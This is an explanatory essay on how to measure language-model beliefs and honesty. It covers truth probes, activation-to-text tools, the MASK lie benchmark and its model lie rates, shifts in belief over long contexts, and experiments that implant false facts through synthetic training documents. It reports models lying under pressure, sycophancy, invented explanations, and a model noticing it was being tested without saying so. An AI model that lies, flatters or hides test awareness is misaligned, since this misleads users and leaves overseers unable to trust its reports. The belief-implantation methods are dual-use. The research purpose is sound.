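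The reversal also occurred when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so it did not depend on the replies coming from another model. In a scripted debate between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model read each side's part. When the researchers ended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the chatbot criticised its earlier replies, the margin recovered substantially but not completely. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing and do not reflect a lasting change in what it knows or believes.

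Fiction changed the margin much less than the conversations did. The margin for questions about the story hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a language model that became conscious. Reading false claims was not enough to reverse the probe, and it seems to have mattered that, in the conversations, the model appeared to have made the claims itself. But the stories and conversations also differed in wording and structure, so the comparison does not isolate that effect.

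The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and largely absent from the 4-billion-parameter one. In Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the opposite-day prompt also reversed the probe, but the researchers couldn't test the rest because the model answered the consciousness questions too poorly without a conversation. Probes trained with CCS did worse than the others, and after a long conversation they often scored below chance even on general questions.

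Lampinen and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers by adjusting its activations before it replied. Without a prior conversation, the adjustment made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely. A researcher who had tested the adjustment only on single questions could not have predicted either result.

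The study covers only a few conversations, all chosen because they were likely to change the model's answers, so it shows that a conversation can reverse a truth probe's output but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers measured activations after the model had read an answer, so the main results do not establish that these activations cause the model's replies.

### Controls for internal readings

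A truth probe's output can depend on cues just as an answer can, so the same controls apply. Suppose a probe rates "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence" as true. If the rating barely changes when an evaluator replaces Conti with an invented composer whose name sounds equally Italian, it is mostly a response to the name. The evaluator can subtract the average rating for such invented composers from the rating for Conti.

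The evaluator should also take the reading after a neutral text, an unrelated premise and a false claim, all of similar length. Lampinen and colleagues' general questions are another useful control. If a conversation lowers the margin for every question, the probe may have stopped working on long prompts. If the margin changes only for questions about the conversation's topic, the conversation has altered how the model represents that topic.

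*Legible Failures* (2026) uses the reverse control. Its facts appear only in the prompt and change on every trial, so a probe that finds the right answer can't be detecting stored knowledge. The study spots errors by looking for disagreement between a probe and the model's answer. This method clearly outperformed asking the same question several times. But it had no clear advantage over measuring how widely the model spread its probability across possible answers, and a probe is worth the extra effort only if it reveals something those probabilities don't.

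### Translating activations into text

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language instead of assigning them a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both copies according to how accurate the reconstruction is.

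The training does not directly reward descriptions for being accurate or even readable, but they became more informative as it continued. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

Such descriptions raise the same question as answers do about where their information comes from. The copy that writes them starts with the same stored knowledge as the model under study. If it says an activation is about a composer from Florence, the city may have been in the activation, or the copy may have recognised the composer and added the birthplace from its own stored knowledge. Descriptions can also include details that the model inferred from the prompt, such as a user's occupation. Invented composers would help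 here too, since neither the model nor the copy could have learned their birthplaces in training.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic is investing in these methods because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so what they write may reveal less about how they reached an answer. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

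## What this implies for measuring beliefs and honesty

On a common definition, someone lies by stating what they believe to be false and intending the listener to accept it as true. A test of honesty therefore needs a baseline of what the model believes, which accuracy tests lack. On an accuracy test, a knowledgeable model that lies whenever lying is useful will score higher than an ignorant model that always reports what it believes.

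### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a belief baseline into a test of 1,500 examples. Each example has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It also has a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives the model a reason to state something false. The procedure has four steps:

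1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement, S.
2. Ask about the proposition neutrally, with only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". Put the direct question three times and, if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, add two related questions.
3. If the answers are consistent, record them as the model's belief, B. If they are not, record that the model has no belief.
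4. Have another model work out which value of the proposition S and B each assert, then compare the two.

The response is a lie if S differs from B and honest if they match. Evasive responses and cases where the model had no belief form a third group. The correct answer is used only for a separate accuracy score, so a model that sincerely repeats a falsehood counts as honest but inaccurate.

The table gives results for five of the models. The last column shows lies as a share of the responses that Ren and colleagues could classify as lies or honest statements.

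| Model | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no belief | Accuracy | Lies as a share of classified statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 72.1% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% | 49% |

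Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but to lie more often (a correlation of −0.60 between computation and honesty score). The honesty score is the share of examples on which a model did not lie, so a model can score well by having few clear beliefs to contradict. This is mainly why Llama 3.2 1B scores 87%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 73%. When Llama did make a classifiable statement, it contradicted its recorded belief about half the time, roughly as often as random answers to yes-or-no questions would. When Ren and colleagues excluded the examples where a model had no belief, the link between computation and lying weakened but did not disappear.

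They also compared the automatic labels with human labels for 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. In a second check, they asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its previous statement had been true, and its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This check is weaker than it looks because GPT-4o could reread the pressure prompt and its own statement and judge them as any other reader would.

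The rates don't estimate how often models lie in ordinary use. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a page that describes the test and ranks newer models, the prompt writers developed the pressure prompts against seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. About half of the disinformation prompts, and 15 to 25% of those in the other categories, also openly ask for a false position.

### When the neutral answer is a guess

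The consistency rule excludes unstable answers, but it can miss a guess that the model repeats. If a model answers "yes" with probability p each time, it gives the same answer three times in a row with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. That is 25% for a coin toss and 73% if the wording makes "yes" 90% likely. The two related questions would catch many random guesses but are less likely to catch guesses based on a name, such as PRISM's consistent answers about invented people.

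Suppose a model has not stored that Freddie Mercury was born in Zanzibar, and answers "London" whenever a neutral prompt asks for his birthplace, because Queen was a British band. The evaluator then tells the model to act as an agent for a company that sells tours of "Mercury's birthplace" in Liverpool, and a customer asks where the singer was born. If the model answers "Liverpool", MASK would record a lie. The model has replaced its best guess with an answer that suits the company, which may be worth detecting. But it has not concealed anything it knew, and it may have answered "Liverpool" only because the city is in the prompt.

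The neutral questions can also miss a belief. If a model has stored the answer "Zanzibar" but can't retrieve it when asked an ordinary question, the evaluator will record the wrong baseline or none. The same happens with hidden knowledge, where a truth probe ranks the right answer first but the model never gives it.

Two controls from earlier experiments would help. The evaluator can ask the neutral questions about invented singers in British bands. If the model answers "London" as consistently for them, its answer for Mercury is poor evidence that it has stored anything about his birth. The evaluator can also keep the role and the city but remove the reason to mislead, for example by having the company sell tours of Liverpool's music clubs. If the model still gives Liverpool as Mercury's birthplace, the pressure to mislead probably did not cause the change.

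MASK has no neutral questions for some examples. In 27% of the examples behind Scale Labs' ranking, the prompt supplies the facts and encourages the model to misreport them. A model can lie about something it has just read, so these examples are relevant to honesty. However, the label depends on the assumption that the model understood and accepted what it read.

### Newer scores and disputed labels

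Several newer models have much higher honesty scores. Scale Labs lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 95.3% with reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 82.1% with reasoning and 72.3% without. It acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score, and that evasions and missing beliefs account for roughly 25 to 35% of responses. A higher score could therefore mean more honest statements, more evasions, or less consistent answers to neutral prompts.

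xAI has reported MASK results for its own models. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true" and reports that training the model to be honest reduced deception. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical article, quotes a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. The rate is 0.67% in the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and 1.90% in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

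The last two figures come from a version called MASK-Rectified, which does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and is aware of doing so. The fall from 71.9% therefore reflects both different models and a different rule for counting lies, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. The new rule also doesn't account for whether the response misleads the listener. A customer who asks a company's chatbot about a product recall may not know it is playing a role, so a false answer could mislead them even if the model is aware of the role.

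Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had similar problems when they collected about 200,000 examples from open-weight models to train lie detectors for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They compared neutral and pressured answers, as MASK does, then asked GPT-5 to review the apparent lies with full information about each case. The review changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the doubtful cases involved sycophancy, in which a model gives up its answer to agree with the user. Adding a user's opinion sometimes changed answers at random, towards the opinion or away from it, but the original rule had counted every change towards it as sycophantic.

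The detectors did well on the types of lie in their training data, where the chance that they rated a random lie above a random honest answer rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75. One explanation that Hopkins and colleagues consider, but didn't test directly, is that some of their "lies" were not lies. A model assigned to represent a company might hold different beliefs in that role, in which case the detectors would have learned to recognise a change of context.

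The same study includes false explanations that may not be dishonest. A star beside one option led models to choose it, and they then justified the choice without mentioning the star. A model may have no access to the cause of its answer, in which case it is inventing a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one. Comparing neutral and pressured answers can show that the star affected the choice, but not that the model knew it did.

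### Beliefs that shift as context accumulates

MASK compares two short prompts, but people often use models in long conversations. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models the same questions about their positions before and after a long task. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas or requests that raised safety concerns for ten rounds. In another, a model read political texts of up to 80,000 words. In a third, a model searched for material and wrote its own research report.

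Geng and colleagues measured both what the models stated and how they acted. To measure actions, they gave a model a practical task and a choice of actions or software tools, each of which implied a position. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for example, would imply some support for veganism. Another model judged which position the choice reflected. Each table entry gives the share of stated positions that changed, followed by the same share for positions implied by actions.

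| Model | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7%; 40.6% | 13.5%; 10.1% | 1.7%; 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9%; 40.0% | 18.4%; 17.8% | 10.6%; 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4%; 23.9% | 12.2%; 9.1% | 10.1%; 8.1% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | 27.2%; 23.3% | 10.8%; 24.7% |

Grok 4's 27.2% was measured on political questions after reading, and GPT-5's 54.7% on moral and safety questions after debate. GPT-5's figure rose to as much as 72.7% when one model used a set persuasion technique instead of debating freely. Stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

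Unlike the question of where Mercury was born, most of these questions have no agreed answer, and Geng and colleagues chose the safety requests because one model had accepted them and another had refused. A model could reasonably change its position on a moral dilemma after hearing an argument. The results are therefore weak evidence of how easily a conversation would change an answer about a capital city, though a user who relies on a model for advice would still want to know about the shifts.

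### Changed belief, adopted role or no belief

The most direct reading is that the conversation changed what the model believed. Since the weights stayed the same, such a change could last only while the conversation remained in the prompt. It should also depend on the evidence and arguments the model read. To test this, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences in the political texts that were most relevant to each question. On a smaller set of questions, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its positions after reading the complete conservative texts, and the same percentage after reading them without the 200 most relevant sentences. They conclude that the general framing of the texts mattered more than particular information. But a program selected the sentences by similarity of meaning, so it may have missed some of the important arguments.

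A second possibility is that the model adopted a role. It might have continued the conversation as someone who had argued for the new position, or answered as a reader of conservative books would. A role would explain why hiding the relevant sentences made so little difference. It also fits the results of Lampinen and colleagues, whose replayed conversations reversed a truth probe only on the topic discussed. The model's choice of tools doesn't distinguish a role from a changed belief, because a model playing a role consistently would choose tools to match.

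Or the model may have had no stable position. If it answered two-option questions at random, about half of its answers would change without any persuasion, which is close to GPT-5's 54.7%. But random answering can't explain a rate of 72.7%, which is well above half. GPT-5 also changed only 1.7% of its stated political positions after doing research, so it did not answer those questions at random. Instability remains a serious possibility for the smaller shifts. The main results do not include how often each model changed its answer when asked again after reading an irrelevant text, and earlier work with simulated colleagues found that some models revise many answers even when the colleagues only say they are unsure.

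An evaluator could separate the three explanations better by adding conditions. Replacing the debate with a neutral text of the same length would show how unstable the answers are. Keeping the roles but weakening the arguments would show whether the quality of the arguments matters. The evaluator could also end the debate and ask for an assessment that ignores the assigned side. If the model returned to its original answer, that would favour the role explanation, although the model might also have taken the request as a cue to do so. All three explanations can be partly right for the same answer.

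### How deeply an implanted fact is held

Tests of belief would be easier to judge if evaluators knew what a model had been taught. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore planted facts in models and measured how far the models treated them as genuine. One planted fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, though the usual temperature is 350 °F.

The researchers compared three methods of getting a model to accept false facts. They tested 24 facts, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they gave the model a persuasive prompt, edited selected weights, or trained it on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The table summarises how each method did on three kinds of test.

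| Test | Example | Persuasive prompt | Edited weights | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in other reasoning | Write code for a smart oven; estimate a bakery's equipment budget | Mostly passed | Failed | Mostly passed |
| Survival under challenge | Argue with another model for four turns; look for errors in a text that states the fact | Failed | Failed | Passed, except on many blatant falsehoods |
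| Internal resemblance to ordinary facts | See whether a truth probe rates the false claim true and the real fact false | Mostly passed | Performed poorly | Mostly passed |

The prompting results suggest that relying on any one test is risky. A fact given only in the prompt influenced distantly related calculations and changed the output of a truth probe, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Abandoning it may sometimes have been reasonable. In one challenge, the model was told that its training had included something false and was asked what it "actually" believed, which is a good reason to disregard an earlier instruction.

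The plausibility of the false facts made a large difference. They ranged from recent events that the model could not have learned about to claims such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Models trained on documents kept most of the plausible facts even when told to reason from first principles, and longer reasoning had little effect in a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B. One model used the false gravity law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text, so neither response alone is enough to determine what that model believed.

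Before the training, the model also already favoured many of the false claims about recent events, because the real events had been surprising. An evaluator has to subtract that starting rate from the agreement measured after training before crediting a method with implanting a belief.

Slocum and colleagues ran a more demanding internal test by training a probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and tested the probe on facts it had not been trained on. The probe identified most of the false ones, but it failed on all the facts dated after the model's training and on three of the five about earlier events. Its successes do not show that the model disbelieved those facts, because the probe may have detected traces of the invented documents' style. Those documents used more words expressing surprise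 than ordinary web text does.

These tests only partly separate belief from trained recitation. They rule out the simplest form of recitation, since a model that had only memorised one sentence about cakes would not change a bakery's budget. But each set of documents described an imagined world where the fact was true, including some of its consequences, so a model could have learned part of its "reasoning" from the documents. A stricter experiment would leave certain consequences out of the documents and test only those. It would also challenge the model about true facts that had appeared equally often in training, because frequent repetition alone might make a model keep asserting a claim when challenged.

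Tests of a model's related answers and actions could not distinguish a belief from a recited claim that guided all of them. Under the working definition of belief as a stable answer that guides other answers and actions, such a claim would count as a belief, even if the model had not learned it from evidence. The definition still requires the evaluator to check more than whether the model repeats the claim.

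Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model treat any fact in a marked field of its prompt as something it had learned in training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the field before each document. They then put new facts in the field. For example, if the field said that New York was the capital of Canada and lay in the Himalayas, they could ask the model how high Canada's capital is above sea level.

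A response counted as belief only if it followed the fact in the prompt and never named the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the share of responses that met this test rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When the original model followed such a fact, it almost always said that the information came from the prompt. The trained model often presented the fact as its own knowledge and invented supporting details. Arguments against the fact still changed its answers more easily than those of a model trained on that fact alone.

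An evaluator who saw only these answers could easily mistake a fact from the prompt for one stored in the model. Removing the field helps tell the two apart. At the training settings the researchers chose, belief without the field stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the answers depended on the field.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for following the fact without mentioning its source, even in its written reasoning. This raised the belief rate on several tests, but they acknowledge that it may have taught the model only to stop mentioning the source, and that behaviour alone can't distinguish believing a fact from going along with it. To check, they used a tool that translates activity in the middle layers into words, and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". When the field contained a false fact, these terms were common in the original model but about as rare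 in the trained models as they were for true facts. This is some evidence against hidden disbelief, although a model could represent disbelief in a form that the tool doesn't detect.

### One question, five cases

An evaluator can combine the controls from the previous sections to test one question, "Where was Freddie Mercury born?" The evaluator asks it in several neutral wordings, then after an unrelated sentence about Nairobi. The next version uses Mercury's birth name, Farrokh Bulsara, which may help a model retrieve the fact. To control for that cue, the evaluator also asks about invented people with similar names. Finally, the evaluator has the model play an agent for a company that sells tours of "Mercury's birthplace" in London, and a customer asks the question. The answers in the table are illustrations.

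| Case | Neutral wordings | After "Nairobi" | With the birth name | To the customer | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable true answer | Zanzibar | Zanzibar | Zanzibar | Zanzibar | Knowledge, honestly reported |
| Stable false answer | London | London | London | London | Error, honestly reported |
| Answer follows the cue | London | Nairobi | Mumbai | London | Ignorance |
| Knowledge not retrieved | London | London | Zanzibar, but not for the invented people | London | Failure of retrieval |
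| Stable answer contradicted under pressure | Zanzibar | Zanzibar | Zanzibar | London | Possible dishonesty |

The customer hears "London" in four of the five cases, but only the last suggests a lie. A model with the stable false answer has told the customer what it believes, and the remedy is to correct its knowledge. A model whose answer follows the cue should have said that it didn't know. It was poorly calibrated, meaning that it expressed more confidence than was justified, and training it to admit ignorance would help more than training it not to lie. If the model could not retrieve the fact, a better question or some reasoning might be enough.

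A true statement can also be dishonest. A museum in Zanzibar might use a model that consistently gives the same false answer about where Freddie Mercury was born. If that model told a visitor he was born in Zanzibar, the statement would be correct, but MASK would rightly treat it as contradicting the model's belief.

In the last case, the evaluator should make two further checks before calling the answer a lie. The word "London" in the prompt could have changed the answer through contextual entrainment, so the first check is to mention a London company without claiming that Mercury was born there. The second is to repeat the test. Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and found at least one lie in 63.0% of examples for GPT-4o, compared with 44.5% when they ran it once. Counting any lie in ten runs catches occasional lies, but it can also count random errors as lies. A model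 that contradicted itself at random on 5% of attempts would have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten.

The model's actions in the same conversation could provide better evidence. Suppose the agent also has a tool for requesting birth certificates, and its manager asks it to obtain Mercury's. If the model tells the customer "London" but sends the request to Zanzibar, it is still using the fact it denied, which would be strong evidence that the role didn't change its belief. If it sends the request to London, the evaluator can't tell whether the conversation changed the answer the model relies on or the model is playing the role consistently. No published study appears to have applied this test to ordinary facts that a model had first been shown to know.

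Intent remains harder to establish than contradiction. Ren and colleagues build intent into their scenarios and don't check it separately. A model asked to write dialogue for a dishonest tour guide would produce the same sentence about London without deceiving anyone, because the person who asked knows it is fiction.

### The case that models only play roles

Someone may object that a language model has no self apart from the characters it plays, so there are no underlying beliefs to compare with its statements. A base model learns to continue text by every sort of writer, including liars, novelists and people who are wrong. Further training makes a helpful assistant its usual character, but does not give it a separate self. An actor who plays a doctor has beliefs of his own that we can ask about offstage, but a model produces every answer in response to some prompt, so it has no equivalent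 of being offstage. Even MASK's neutral condition begins by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. On this view, the benchmark compares the statements of two characters and wrongly counts the difference as a lie.

The experiments support this objection. After Lampinen and colleagues replayed the conversation about chakras, neither the model's answers nor the truth probe showed any sign of a truer belief beneath the role. If an evaluator requires beliefs to be entirely independent of context, language models probably have none.

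That standard is stricter than an evaluator needs. The same conversation only slightly lowered the model's accuracy on general facts. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that the same arguments made models abandon some implanted facts but not others. The stability of answers can vary from fact to fact within a single model, and an evaluator can measure it by counting how often an answer stays the same across contexts that should not affect it. An answer that stays the same in nearly all of them lets people predict what the model will do in a new situation, much as the actor's offstage beliefs do for the actor.

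A measure of stability also says how much weight a contradiction deserves. Let u be the share of harmless contexts in which an answer changes, and v the share of pressured contexts in which it does. If pressure only adds to the changes that would have happened anyway, the share of contradictions due to pressure is

(v − u) / v.

If the contradiction rate is 40% under pressure (v) and 2% without it (u), pressure accounts for 95% of the contradictions under pressure. If u is 30%, pressure accounts for only 25% of them, and most of the supposed lies are ordinary instability. The contexts with and without pressure have to be alike in length, format and the words they contain.

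Evaluators still have to decide which contexts should not change a model's answers, and the objection is strongest here. An instruction to give the opposite of the true answer should change what a model says, so a model that obeys it has not revealed an unstable belief. Telling a model that it works as a tour agent should not change its answer about where Mercury was born. A conversation about whether the model is conscious is harder to classify, as is a good argument about a moral dilemma. Evaluators should make these decisions before seeing the results, because otherwise they could explain away any contradiction as the model playing a role.

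The objection that a model only plays characters is stronger for some questions than for others. On moral dilemmas and questions about its own nature, a model may have no answer that persists across reasonable contexts. An honesty test then has nothing to compare the model's statements with, so the evaluator should report the absence of a belief separately instead of including it in the honesty score. For a birthplace or a capital city, the answer a model gives to a neutral prompt may stay the same across hundreds of roles and conversations and change only when a false answer would benefit someone. That pattern is useful to know about even if the speaker is a character, because users have to rely on what the character says.
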